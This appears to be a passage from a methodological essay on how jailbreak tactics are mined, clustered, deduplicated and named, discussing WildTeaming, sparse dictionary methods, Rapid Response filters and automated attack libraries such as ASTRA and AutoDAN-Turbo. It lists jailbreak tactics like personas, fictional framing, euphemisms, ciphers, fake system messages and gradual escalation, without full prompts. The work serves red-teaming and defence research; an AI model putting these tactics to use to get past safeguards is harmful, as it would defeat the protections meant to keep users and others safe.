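| Obscuring explicit language with euphemisms | 5 | Mostly, but at least three apply only to sexual content |
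| Assigning multiple identities | 3 | Partly, since one is about characters who change form |
| Commanding a harmful behaviour | 7 | No, they include a direct order, a narrative structure and a role |

The algorithm's clearest success was merging the seven definitions of fictional scenarios. They use different words, including "fantasy", "imaginative" and "make-believe", but a person could follow any of them and write the same prompt.

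The last cluster seems to have formed because its definitions are worded similarly. All seven contain the word "harmful", and most describe instructing or forcing the model to do something. Most expert catalogues would separate a direct order from a role, as the MLCommons taxonomy does. An embedding represents the whole definition, so stock phrases that GPT-4 repeats can make different tactics look similar.

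A user could disguise a drug or a weapon with the same kind of euphemism, so the tactic isn't specific to sexual content. If definitions that mention sexual content form one cluster and definitions about other subjects form another, the method has counted one tactic twice because the hazards differ. One test of whether a tactic is independent of topic is whether the same change could be made to a request about something else. Euphemism passes this test. The seed tactic of playing a sexual character does not pass as written, although the more general tactic of assigning a persona does.

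It is harder to judge whether different genres should count as separate tactics. One of the most common clusters makes harmful content seem normal by placing it in a story about a competition. A coarse scheme would class this as fiction, but a finer one could treat it as a separate variant because a contest's rules and winner give the characters a reason to do what the user wants. The four seeds for conversations, scripts, JSON and CSV raise the same difficulty. Separating them would be useful if models that resist one often fail against another, but the mining stage did not test this.

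Some entries may not be tactics. The seeds include asking politely, demanding a lot of dialogue and asking for descriptive prose. The researchers classify the last two as distractions that hide the real request, but a user who asks for a story with a lot of dialogue may just want one. GPT-4 would have had trouble noticing this because its instructions described every prompt as a deliberate revision of a simpler harmful request. Many users probably never had a simpler version in mind. To find out whether a feature is a tactic, someone would have to remove it and see whether the model became more likely to refuse.

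Even so, the method found tactics that a team working from earlier papers could easily miss, such as opening with a content warning, stating in advance who is to blame if the model does not comply, and claiming that the people affected have consented. Some of the other tactics it found are less new than the paper suggests. For example, a fake system message that lifts the model's restrictions closely resembles the privilege escalation that Liu and colleagues described in 2023.

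### What the figure of 5,688 depends on

Nearly all the clusters come from GPT-4's definitions. If every mention of a seed tactic carries that seed's fixed definition, all its mentions fall into one cluster, so the 35 seeds can account for at most 35 clusters. The other 5,653 or more would contain only tactics that GPT-4 defined. The paper describes no step in which GPT-4 was given the new tactics it had already named for other prompts, so it could define the same idea again for each prompt, and the clustering had to group the repeated definitions.

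The instructions also influenced how finely GPT-4 divided each prompt. GPT-4 was told to be exhaustive and given a worked example in which a short prompt contains five tactics. Two of the five come from a single sentence, which appeals to the value of research and then says that the request meets the model's ethical guidelines. A different example might have treated that sentence as one tactic. The average of 6.26 tactics per prompt therefore depends partly on the instructions, and another model given the same instructions could divide the prompts differently.

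The embedding model and the threshold then determine which definitions count as the same. Some of the 5,688 clusters already mix different tactics, so a stricter threshold would not simply split them into finer versions of the right categories. The clusters also depend on the clustering algorithm, which the appendix on deduplication does not name, although it does name the embedding model and the threshold.

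Automatic clusters can also reflect who wrote the texts. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis sorted attack instructions into ten clusters. In six of them, only one dataset supplied 15% or more of the instructions, so the clusters may partly follow the habits of each dataset's creators. The clusters were also poorly separated, as measured by the silhouette, which compares how close each item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. The silhouette runs from −1 to 1, and the best score among methods that placed every instruction in a cluster was 0.122. If WildTeaming's definitions overlap similarly, no threshold would mark a natural boundary between tactics.

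The count also depends on the sample, since more prompts would add mentions and almost certainly some new clusters. WildTeaming acknowledges that its two collections may not cover everything real users do. The 20 largest clusters make up only a small part of the total, which the paper takes as a sign of how varied the tactics are. It could also mean that the method split one tactic into many small clusters. Some splitting is likely, because the most common themes in the definitions, such as role-play, coded language and fictional characters, are familiar from the expert catalogues.

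The paper's account of the mining stage reports no results at other thresholds and no manual check of the clusters. The 27 printed definitions can't replace a manual check, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. A fair check would randomly sample pairs of definitions from the same cluster, to estimate how often the method merged different tactics, and pairs from neighbouring clusters, to estimate how often it split one tactic in two. Without those two error rates, we can't tell whether the users in these logs used more than 5,688 tactics or far fewer.

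## Can thousands of tactics be reduced to a few hundred recurring skills?

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extracted 16,901 tactics, which they call "skills", from published attacks and reduced them to about 397 basic ones, which they call "primitives". They describe each skill as a mixture of a few primitives. By contrast, a clustering algorithm that puts each description in one group can create a new group for a blend of two familiar skills. The researchers conclude that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier attacks, and that training a model on such combinations should help it resist attacks it has never seen.

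### From attack papers to named primitives

The team used 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. The pipeline has four steps:

1. Compare attack prompts with the plain requests behind them and list the skills that turn one into the other.
2. Convert each skill's description into a sentence embedding.
3. Find a small set of vectors, called a dictionary, such that adding together a few of them approximately rebuilds any of the embeddings.
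4. Have a language model write a name and a definition for each vector in the dictionary.

The first step resembles WildTeaming's but takes its prompts from research papers instead of chat logs. It produced an average of 528 skills per paper. Few papers contain that many separate ideas, so the list probably includes many near-repeats. One recurring skill is the academic facade, which presents a request as scholarly work. Both Zeng's persuasion method and AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack system, use it.

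The fourth step matters because a dictionary vector is only a list of numbers and may not match any description in the data. Names such as "executable code request" are therefore a language model's interpretation of a vector.

The project summary of *Adversarial Déjà Vu* gives a compression of about 35-fold, but 16,901 divided by 397 is about 43. The difference may be because the team built the dictionary only from the earlier attacks and kept the later ones for testing. In that case, about 14,000 skills would have gone into it.

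### How sparse dictionary learning works

Mairal, Bach and colleagues (2009), in *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding*, give a standard form of the problem. The summary of Dabas's method doesn't state which version the team used, but the standard one shows what any version has to balance. The algorithm looks for the dictionary D and the weights α₁, …, αₙ that minimize

Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² + λ‖αᵢ‖₁ ).

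Here n is the number of skills, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is the embedding of skill i.
- D is a table with k columns, each of which is the vector for one primitive.
- αᵢ is a list of k weights, one for each primitive, and Dαᵢ is the sum of the primitives multiplied by their weights.
- ‖xᵢ − Dαᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the embedding and this reconstruction.
- ‖αᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs.
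- λ is the sparsity penalty, which sets the cost of using larger weights.

The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which is why the method is called sparse. Each column of D has a length of at most 1, because otherwise the algorithm could avoid the penalty by making the columns very long and the weights very small.

Suppose a dictionary has three primitives: a persona at (1, 0, 0), a story at (0, 1, 0) and a disguised word at (0, 0, 1). The skill "have an expert character in a story explain the answer" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6, 0), and λ is 0.1. Weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on the first two primitives rebuild the embedding exactly, at a cost of 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14. Slightly smaller weights leave an error but cost less in total:

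½(0.1² + 0.1²) + 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.13.

No other weights give a lower objective value with this dictionary, so the algorithm represents the skill as 0.7 × persona + 0.5 × story, with zero weight on disguised word.

### Two settings that control granularity

The sparsity penalty, λ, controls how much detail each description keeps. If λ rises to 0.6 in the example, the best weights are 0.2 for the persona and zero for the story, so the description no longer includes the fictional frame. Mairal and colleagues note that no direct formula links λ to the number of nonzero weights, so researchers have to try different values and count how many remain.

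The number of primitives, k, can range from one for everything to one for each skill. A larger dictionary can add combinations of existing primitives as well as finer versions of them. Suppose the example's dictionary gains a fourth primitive at (0.8, 0.6, 0), for a persona inside a story. With λ at 0.1, the algorithm can now describe the skill with a single weight of 0.9, and the sum of reconstruction error and weight penalty falls from 0.13 to 0.095. Storing a common combination as its own primitive gives a lower sum than building it from parts, even when the dictionary already has those parts.

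*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same effect with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each of three colours and three shapes, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, and describe the blue square with one. The paper reports such combinations in dictionaries learned from language models, including an entry for Einstein that could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also split entries and added new ones. In an earlier study that the paper cites, one entry for Base64 text became three in a larger dictionary, for letters, digits and encoded text.

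Leask and colleagues conclude that choosing a dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand. The settings used in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* produced about 397 primitives, and an average of five to seven were active when reconstructing an unseen skill. The project summary says this dictionary keeps its explanatory power despite the compression, but doesn't explain how the team chose the dictionary's size or penalty.

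The 397 primitives are not directly comparable with WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters, because a skill can combine several primitives. There are 78,606 ways to choose two of the 397 and about 80 billion ways to choose five, so the dictionary can distinguish far more tactics than the clusters can, even though it has fewer units.

### Do earlier skills explain later attacks?

To test their hypothesis, Dabas and colleagues built the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and used it to reconstruct skills from later attacks. For each later skill, the project page lists the best-matching primitives and their weights.

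As the dictionary was built from more attacks, the explanation score rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4. The team interprets the plateau as evidence that later attacks contain less and less that is new. If so, defenders have a finite set of skills to learn, even if attackers keep writing new prompts.

The rise alone is weak evidence because adding a vector to a dictionary can never make the best reconstruction worse, since the algorithm can give the new vector a weight of zero. Relearning the dictionary or scoring the explanations differently could change this, but some improvement would be likely even if the later attacks were quite original. The plateau is more informative, although it could also reflect a limit of the scoring method, which the project summary does not explain.

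The cut-off also leaves only about three months of later papers. Attack designers read each other's work, and papers published within a few months of each other may have been in progress at the same time. The test therefore shows how well the dictionary covers the next few months of research, but it does not show whether the same 397 primitives would explain attacks from 2026.

The number of active primitives also complicates the claim that skills recur. If a later attack reused an old skill unchanged, one primitive should be enough to describe it, or one weight should be much larger than the rest. The average is five to seven, which suggests that many later skills are blends. The hypothesis allows for blends, but a successful reconstruction is less surprising when it uses more primitives.

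A useful comparison would be to use the same dictionary to reconstruct descriptions of things other than jailbreaks, such as sales techniques or advice on writing essays. Some of these would share words with jailbreak tactics, since salespeople also invoke authority and urgency. If the dictionary reconstructed them almost as well as it did later jailbreaks, its success would be better evidence of its flexibility than of how attacks develop.

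### Can a good reconstruction use the wrong units?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an algorithm that reconstructs its data well has found the right units. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns a dictionary, usually for a language model's activations. The team made artificial data by mixing about 20 vectors at a time from a known set of 3,200, then checked how many of the 3,200 each autoencoder recovered.

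In the more realistic version of the test, some vectors were much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true vectors, and the fourth recovered 43%. The vectors they recovered were mainly the most common ones. A jailbreak dictionary could also reconstruct most descriptions well while missing rare tactics, which are often the ones defenders most need to know about.

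Readable names are not strong evidence either. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with versions in which some components stayed at or near random values. On activations from real language models, the constrained versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise finds that high reconstruction and interpretation scores can coexist with poor recovery of known features.

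These results come from activations, not from descriptions of jailbreaks, and the problem may be easier for Dabas's dictionary. Korznikov et al. used dictionaries with 32 times as many entries as the data had dimensions, and they note that a small ratio makes recovery simpler. Embeddings often have several hundred dimensions, so Dabas's 397 primitives would give a much smaller ratio. The experiments still show that the two scores alone cannot establish that the primitives are real units.

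*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that an optimal dictionary must satisfy. One is that no entry is active only when another particular entry is active. Suppose attackers only ever use a professional motive together with a persona. An optimal dictionary could not then have one entry for personas in general and another for the motive. It might instead have one entry for personas with a motive and another for personas without one, even if a person would naturally treat persona and motive as separate ideas. Dorrell also found that real dictionaries satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them as the test data became less similar to it. A dictionary learned from older attacks could likewise violate them on much later ones.

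### Similar descriptions and different effects

Even a dictionary that divides skill descriptions well might not divide attacks well, because skills with similar descriptions can work for different reasons. Suppose two skills are both described as claiming authority. One works because the model follows instructions that seem to come from a developer, and the other because the model treats a question from someone claiming to be a doctor as legitimate. Their embeddings may be close, but a developer who stops the model from following fake system messages would block only the first. Kirch and colleagues' probes often failed on attack methods missing from their training data, which is another reason to doubt that all attacks work alike inside a model.

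Conversely, a sparse reconstruction keeps most of a description but may drop a small part that matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that a small component of a model's activations can have a large effect on its behaviour, and the same could be true of a skill. For example, an instruction to begin the reply with three given words might take up little of the description but still determine whether the model refuses.

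Adding vectors also doesn't show how tactics interact. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied all 132 ordered pairs of 12 simple changes to 520 harmful prompts and tested the resulting prompts on three models. Most pairs did no better than their parts, and some changes interfered with each other or were structurally incompatible. A few pairs worked better than either change alone. The results also varied between models.

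A weighted sum cannot represent most of this. It ignores the order of the primitives, but translating a prompt and then putting it in a story can produce a different text from doing the two in reverse. The sum is also the same for every model. The dictionary may therefore describe the contents of attacks well but be a poor guide to which combinations will succeed.

### A defence trained on combinations

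Dabas and colleagues' defence, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), is a partial answer to these objections. It combines several primitives to rewrite a harmful request, then trains the model on many such rewrites. One example joins a request for executable code to a story that establishes authority. If the primitives captured only similarities in wording, this training would be less likely to protect a model against attacks it had not seen.

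The team trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, and compared ASCoT with other defences. They report less harmful output on unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, without an excessive rise in refusals of harmless requests. They also compared an ASCoT model with two commercial reasoning models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. It was competitive overall and did better than o4-mini on most families of attack, with a similar rate of unnecessary refusals. The paper's abstract gives no success rates, so readers can't tell from it how many attacks still get through.

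Protection improved as training covered more skills, and adding data alone did not explain the improvement. Training on deeper combinations of skills also helped against attacks that use several skills. These results support using varied tactics in training, but they don't show that these primitives are the right units, because other ways of dividing the same attacks could also produce varied training data.

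A stronger test would change the source of the tactics but keep the number of training prompts and the number of tactics per prompt the same. One model would train on combinations from the learned dictionary, another on combinations from an expert catalogue, and a third on combinations of skills picked at random from the original 16,901. If the first model resisted new attacks best, the dictionary would account for some of that resistance.

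*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trains a defence on "meta-operations", the basic changes from which attacks are built. It reports attack success below 5% for three attack methods made from operations in the training set, and the defence also worked against four methods built from different operations. In a further experiment, the training operations came from two or three attack methods chosen from a pool of five, and one pair gave especially good protection against unseen attacks. Defences trained on combinations may therefore generalize best to attacks related to those that supplied the operations.

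### What does a defence generalize across?

A tactic can also be defined by its response to a defence. If training on one version of an attack stops the other versions, a defender can treat them all as one tactic, however they are described. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the clearest evidence on this, although it was designed to study how quickly a developer can block an attack after seeing a few examples.

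They chose six attack strategies and created one or more unseen variants of each.

| Strategy | What the defence saw | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another model rewrites a request until it works | Adds translation, random characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | A request nested in a table or a program | A request nested in a paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | An instruction to add a warning instead of refusing | Also dictates the opening |
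| Many-shot | Many examples of harmful answers | More examples |
| Crescendo | Gradual escalation over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | A Caesar cipher or numerical character codes | Morse code |

The defence started from as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarized the strategy behind the example and wrote similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The most effective method used these prompts to train a filter that checks a user's input before the main model answers. Averaged over three main models, including GPT-4o, it cut the success rate by 99.6% for the observed strategies and by 93.6% for the unseen variants. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

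The result suggests that the filter treated several differently worded attacks as one unit. For example, Inie and colleagues would list different encodings as separate techniques, while Peng's benchmark treats Morse code as a variant of the cipher strategy. But some of the variants also use elements of other strategies. The Crescendo variant encodes messages, and the filter had already learned from an encoded example of the cipher strategy. The filter may have succeeded on that variant by combining two lessons, much as Dabas and colleagues hope, rather than by recognizing escalation in general.

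The prompts generated from each example also affected what the filter learned. With only repeated copies of the original example, attacks succeeded an average of 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of generated prompts. The size of the unit depended partly on which features of the example the generating model treated as essential and which it changed. Peng and colleagues found that the model sometimes failed to preserve the original strategy.

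The filter in their experiment had seen an example of all six strategies, so the experiment does not test whether protection extends to a new one. *ARMOR* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It describes a model that uses a library of strategies to work out the real intent behind a prompt. In one experiment, the researchers removed three strategies from the training data: coded language, role-based pressure to comply, and disguise through formatting. Together these made up 20.7% of the strategy-based training examples. The retrained model was still safer against the three strategies than two competing defences were, and adding the strategies to its library afterwards improved it further. Some of what the model learned therefore applied to strategies missing from its training, but information about each strategy still helped.

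Wide generalization can also make this test uninformative, because a defence that reacts to the harmful request can stop many tactics without distinguishing any of them. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales attention heads, the components through which a model relates different parts of a text. After training on harmful requests that contained no jailbreak, it rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% after training on plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks and GCG strings together.

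The choice of defence therefore affects which tactics count as the same. Let g(A→B) be the fraction by which training on tactic A reduces the success rate of tactic B. If B succeeds 50% of the time before training and 5% afterwards, g(A→B) is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. A table of these values for every pair would show which tactics a defence treats alike. g(A→B) need not equal g(B→A). For example, training on many kinds of persona might stop an attack that uses a doctor persona, while training on the doctor persona alone might leave other personas effective.

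Peng's team also tested a filter that used regular expressions, which match particular patterns of characters. It blocked the observed attacks well but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the trained filter did. A table for the regular expressions would split some strategies that a table for the trained filter would keep together, and a table for AttentionSwitch might group nearly everything together.

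## When are two tactics the same, and what should they be called?

Grouping tactics by how a defence responds to them requires a trained defence and many tests. People who build automated attack systems need a quicker method. Many of these systems keep a strategy library, a collection of tactics to choose from in later attacks. When such a system finds a tactic that works, it must either add it to the library as a new entry or count it as another case of an existing entry. It could decide this in at least five ways.

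| What the test compares | Two entries are the same tactic if | How the test can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Their names match or nearly match | Two authors use one name for different things |
| Definitions | Their definitions mean much the same | A story and a persona share stock phrases |
| Changes to the prompt | They alter a request in similar ways | One persona takes a line in one prompt and a page in another |
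| Conditions of use | They suit the same requests or refusals | A story and a persona suit the same requests |
| Effects | They succeed on the same requests and models | A misspelling and a cipher both get past one filter |

### Five definitions and two thresholds

Suppose a library receives these five definitions:

- A: Present the request as a scene in a novel.
- B: Present the request as a scene in which an expert explains the answer.
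- C: Have the model play an expert who answers the request.
- D: Replace a revealing word with a euphemism.
- E: Replace a revealing word with an invented code name.

An embedding model might produce the following cosine similarities, which are invented for this example.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.86 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
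| D | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.78 |
| E | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.75, A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. The number of tactics then depends on the clustering rule.

| Clustering rule | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| One match is enough to join a cluster | 2 clusters: ABC, DE | 4 clusters: AB, C, D, E |
| Every pair in a cluster must match | 3 clusters: AB, C, DE | 4 clusters: AB, C, D, E |

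The stricter rule groups B with A because they are the more similar pair. Neither rule works well at 0.75, because B combines the other two tactics. The looser rule uses B to link a story and a persona that have little in common, and under the stricter one, the grouping doesn't show that B also contains a persona.

The order in which definitions arrive can also affect which ones are merged. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes a library of strategies for improving mathematical proofs written in the programming language Lean. It compares each new strategy with the ones it has already kept. If the example library did the same with a threshold of 0.75 and received A first, it would merge B into A and keep C as a new entry, since C does not match A. If it received B first, it would merge both A and C into B.

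*Lean Refactor* treats a new strategy as a duplicate if its embedding similarity to an existing one is 0.9 or more. Below that, a language model compares it with the closest existing strategies, because embeddings tend to underestimate the similarity of paraphrases, especially when two descriptions use different terms or levels of abstraction.

### Asking a model whether two definitions match

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to decide whether two strategies are the same. After each attack, the system scores the result from 1 to 10, and the model writes a name for the strategy, a description and advice on using it. The model then compares the strategy with those already in the library and returns the existing entry if it finds a match. The model is told to match two strategies only if their underlying technique and intent are identical.

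"Intent" is ambiguous here. If it means what the attacker wants to obtain, the library will split tactics by hazard, as WildTeaming's clustering may have done with euphemisms.

To look for duplicates that the model had missed, the ASTRA team compared the entries using embeddings. The paper gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of remaining entries:

| Library | Before the check | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.85 |
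|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | 168 | 167 | 145 | 114 |
| Effective | 134 | 134 | 123 | 99 |
| Promising | 116 | 116 | 111 | 95 |
| Total | 418 | 417 | 379 | 308 |

The team concludes that the vast majority of the strategies are semantically unique. That is a fair summary at a similarity threshold of 0.95, but a threshold of 0.85 removes more than a quarter of the entries, and the analysis doesn't show which threshold is right. WildTeaming's threshold of 0.75 can't answer that either, because different embedding models can give the same pair of texts different similarities.

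The check is partly circular. A language model made the merges and embeddings tested them, but both methods depend on descriptions that the same model wrote. Stock phrases in those descriptions could distort the results of both, as they may have distorted WildTeaming's clustering, and both could miss a duplicate that the model described in two very different ways. The paper reports no comparison with human judgements of sameness and no test of whether supposedly distinct strategies work on different requests.

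The table also counts duplicates only within each library. ASTRA puts a strategy in the effective library if it scores 10, the promising library if it scores above 5 but below 10, and the ineffective library otherwise. The same tactic can therefore enter two libraries after doing well on one request and badly on another. The paper's examples include a promising strategy and an ineffective one that both present harmful material as academic work. They may differ in other ways, but checking within each library cannot show whether they are duplicates.

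### Comparing the change to the prompt

Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, compared what attacks do to a request instead of how somebody describes them. Their system, JailExpert, keeps a record of each attack with the original request I, the finished prompt J, the method that turned one into the other, and the numbers of successes and failures. It groups the records by

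Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I),

where Φ is a text-embedding model. Subtracting the request should remove its topic and leave the tactic.

In the ideal case, subtracting the request's embedding from the finished prompt's embedding leaves only the tactic. Suppose two requests on different topics have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and adding a persona raises the third number by 1. The finished prompts are then (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Both differences are (0, 0, 1), so the two attacks match exactly.

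A long template may instead leave the request with almost no effect on the embedding. If both finished prompts have the embedding (0, 0, 1), their cosine similarity is 1, but the differences are (−1, 0, 1) and (0, −1, 1), which have a similarity of only 0.5. Subtraction here puts the topic back into the comparison and makes one template look like two tactics. Real embeddings probably fall between these extremes.

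Wang and colleagues report that the differences separated attacks into distinct groups. They judged the groups by silhouette score, which does not measure whether they correspond to tactics. The records also came from four attack methods with very different styles. For example, one wraps requests in code for decrypting them, and another places them in stories. The groups may partly reflect these styles, much as some clusters in *PIAtlas* may reflect the habits of whoever created a dataset.

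The team took the idea from Ball and colleagues' work on differences in activations, but used text embeddings because outsiders cannot inspect the activations of commercial models. This changes what the test can detect, because a text embedding stays the same whichever model is targeted, unlike an activation difference.

JailExpert's success and failure counts could provide a separate check on its groups. If attacks in one group had very different success rates on the same model and similar requests, the group would probably contain more than one tactic. But the system uses the counts to choose which attack to try, not to revise the groups. When a group's representative method fails, the system also adds a failure to every record that used that method, which makes such differences harder to see.

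### Comparing the conditions of use

*TRACE* (Zeng, Xiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attacks AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The system keeps a library of strategies, each stored with the kinds of task and refusal it suits and a history of its results. Before storing a strategy, the system removes details such as file names and specific targets. It merges a new strategy into an existing one only if the two have both compatible conditions of use and an equivalent interaction structure (the stages the conversation goes through).

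Requiring both conditions prevents some obvious mistakes, such as merging a story with a persona that might suit the same requests but has a different structure, or merging two strategies that might have the same stages but suit entirely different tasks. But "compatible" and "equivalent" can be as hard to judge as "same". The paper gives no measure of compatibility or equivalence and reports no test of the merges.

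TRACE distinguishes more clearly than ASTRA between what a strategy is and how well it works. It records a strategy's results separately for each kind of task, so the strategy can count as effective for one kind and ineffective for another without becoming two entries. ASTRA divides strategies by score, which doesn't prevent this duplication.

TRACE also has a rule for changing entries, which applies only when the same failure recurs often enough. The system then revises the entry if the existing structure can accommodate the change, and otherwise creates a new variant. The library grew to more than 30 strategies this way, although the total depends on which changes count as revisions.

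### Comparing the effect on a target

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a strategy partly by its effect, as text that, when added to an attack, raises the score a judging model gives it. When one attempt scores higher than another, a summarizing model compares the two prompts, then names and defines the apparent cause of the difference.

When one attempt scores higher than another, the score doesn't show which change made the difference. If the second prompt adds a persona and also disguises a word, the summarizing model may attribute the improvement to the persona when only the disguise caused it. The judging model could also have scored the second answer higher by mistake.

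A higher score also doesn't show that the strategy is new. AutoDAN-Turbo uses a strategy's effect to decide whether it is worth recording. To prevent duplicates, it gives the summarizing model the existing names and definitions and tells it not to repeat them, so whether a strategy counts as the same as an old one depends on how the model reads the definitions.

The size of the library depends on the models that run the system. The library had 73 strategies when Gemma 7B wrote both the attacks and the summaries, and 56 when Llama 3 70B did. In another experiment, the team started with 21 strategies found using Llama 2 7B. The library stayed at 21 when that model attacked seven different targets, but grew to between 23 and 35 when six other models took over as attackers. The count therefore reflects what the attacking models can devise and how they describe it, as well as the target's weaknesses.

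Combinations of strategies also add to the count. When the team added seven human-designed strategies to the system while its library was empty, the library ended with 7 to 9 more entries than it would otherwise have had. When they added the same seven after the system had run for 3,000 iterations without finding anything new, the gain was 12 to 14. The team attributes the difference to a fuller library offering more strategies to combine, and one strategy in the paper has "Combo" in its name. Such entries raise the same problem as definition B, because a library can grow without acquiring any new basic tactics.

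*DARWIN* (2026) describes a library that grew from 50 strategies to 200. The method removes candidates that mean the same thing as an existing strategy and tests the others on a fixed set of prompts. The test filters out strategies that don't work, but two strategies that succeed on the same prompts would both pass.

A better way to detect a difference is to measure what an entry adds. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tests attacks on guards, which are safeguards that enforce rules on AI agents. It runs the old collection of strategies and an expanded one on the same inputs. A new entry counts as a "production" strategy if it gets past the guard in at least one case where the old collection failed. The collection grew from 18 strategies to 25. Four of the seven additions were production strategies, and together they added six new successes. The other three were "exploration" strategies, which had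 to succeed at least once without lowering the total but didn't have to add anything new.

Six cases are few, and some may be due to chance if the attacking model writes different prompts on each run. Running the old collection twice would show how many new successes appear without any new strategy. The system also merges strategies with the same meaning, so it does not rely on effect alone.

Even in a large and reliable test of effect, a tester must compare results on individual requests as well as averages, because two tactics with the same success rate may succeed on different requests. Suppose definitions D and E, the euphemism and the code name, each succeed on four of ten requests. If both succeed on requests 1 to 4, E adds nothing to a library that already has D. If E instead succeeds on requests 5 to 8, adding it doubles the number of requests covered.

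The answer can also change. If both tactics succeed on requests 1 to 4 and the developer then blocks euphemisms, the code name becomes useful even though its definition hasn't changed. Effects are a good basis for deciding which entries to keep for a particular target, but a poor one for permanent identities, because two tactics could merge when one model comes out and separate again with the next.

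### Merging too much or too little

Merging two different tactics can hide a weakness, just as the average for the goal-conflict family hid the success of prefix injection. A developer who tests or trains on one example from a merged entry may also pick a version that hardly works.

Duplicates split the evidence about a strategy. If a system revises a strategy after three similar failures, three copies with one failure each won't trigger a revision. Duplicates also take up space when a system shows an attacking model only a few strategies at a time. In ASTRA, 7% to 17% of the ten entries retrieved for an attack were duplicates at a threshold of 0.85, depending on the library. At 0.90 the range was 2% to 6%, so duplicates took up a modest share of the space at either threshold.

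Unmerged duplicates may be a larger problem in chat logs. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports 2,526 clusters from one collection of conversations and 3,903 from the other, but 5,688 from the two combined. If pooling the data left the clusters unchanged, only 741 appeared in both collections. The two groups of users may have used mostly different tactics, but an algorithm that split each tactic into many small clusters would produce the same small overlap.

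Whether it is worse to merge two different tactics or to list the same tactic twice depends on how the library is used. Someone searching for attacks may prefer a few duplicates to a missed variant, while someone counting tactics needs to limit both errors. Duplicates are easier to correct because both entries still exist. Undoing a bad merge requires the original definitions and results, so a library should keep them under the merged entry.

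People could check the merges by reading pairs of prompts without seeing the model-written names or definitions. Pairs with similarities just above or below the threshold would be the most useful, because mistakes are most likely there. Two readers should judge each pair independently. They should also be able to answer "one is a kind of the other" or "one contains the other", because if they could only choose "same" or "different", they would have to give a wrong answer for definitions A and B.

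### Why names drift

WildTeaming compared tactics by their definitions because GPT-4's names for the same tactic varied so much. People also give the same tactic different names. The expert catalogues have three names for gradual escalation, and matching by name would count it as three tactics.

Names that models write are especially unstable if the model processes one prompt at a time and names whatever seems most prominent in it. The ASTRA paper lists strategies called "Fictional Content Masking", "Educational Framing with Expert Persona" and "Contextualization". The definition of "Contextualization" covers both professional and fictional settings, so it includes much of what the other two describe, but the name doesn't show that it is broader.

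A name can also stop fitting its entry. One of ASTRA's ineffective strategies has "Academic Philosophical Framing" in its name, but the example stored with it is about designing a video game. Readers might therefore classify the example as fiction, though the name would lead them to expect essays and seminars. Merging makes such mismatches more likely, because an entry may keep its first name after taking in prompts that the name does not describe.

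### Levels, identifiers and versions

Computer security has dealt with similar problems for years. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public list of software and hardware weaknesses, gives each weakness a number and a level of abstraction. The four main levels, from broadest to narrowest, are pillar, class, base and variant. For example, injection is a class, cross-site scripting (in which a website passes an attacker's code to its visitors) is a base weakness within it, and particular forms of cross-site scripting are variants. A base entry should be specific enough to suggest ways of detecting or preventing the weakness.

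A jailbreak library could likewise record disguise as a class, encoding as a base entry and Base64 as a variant. It would not have to either merge encoding with Base64 or count them as two equal tactics. "Contextualization" could be the parent of the fictional and educational strategies. Two libraries could then be compared by counting entries at the same level, although their editors would still have to agree on what belongs at each level.

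A list can change without making its old labels useless. In 2020, for example, MITRE reorganized ATT&CK, its catalogue of the methods attackers use against computer systems, to add sub-techniques. The use of PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, had been technique T1086 and became T1059.001, a sub-technique of T1059, which covers command and scripting tools in general. MITRE marked the old number as revoked and linked it to the new one, so a reader who finds T1086 in an older report can still look it up.

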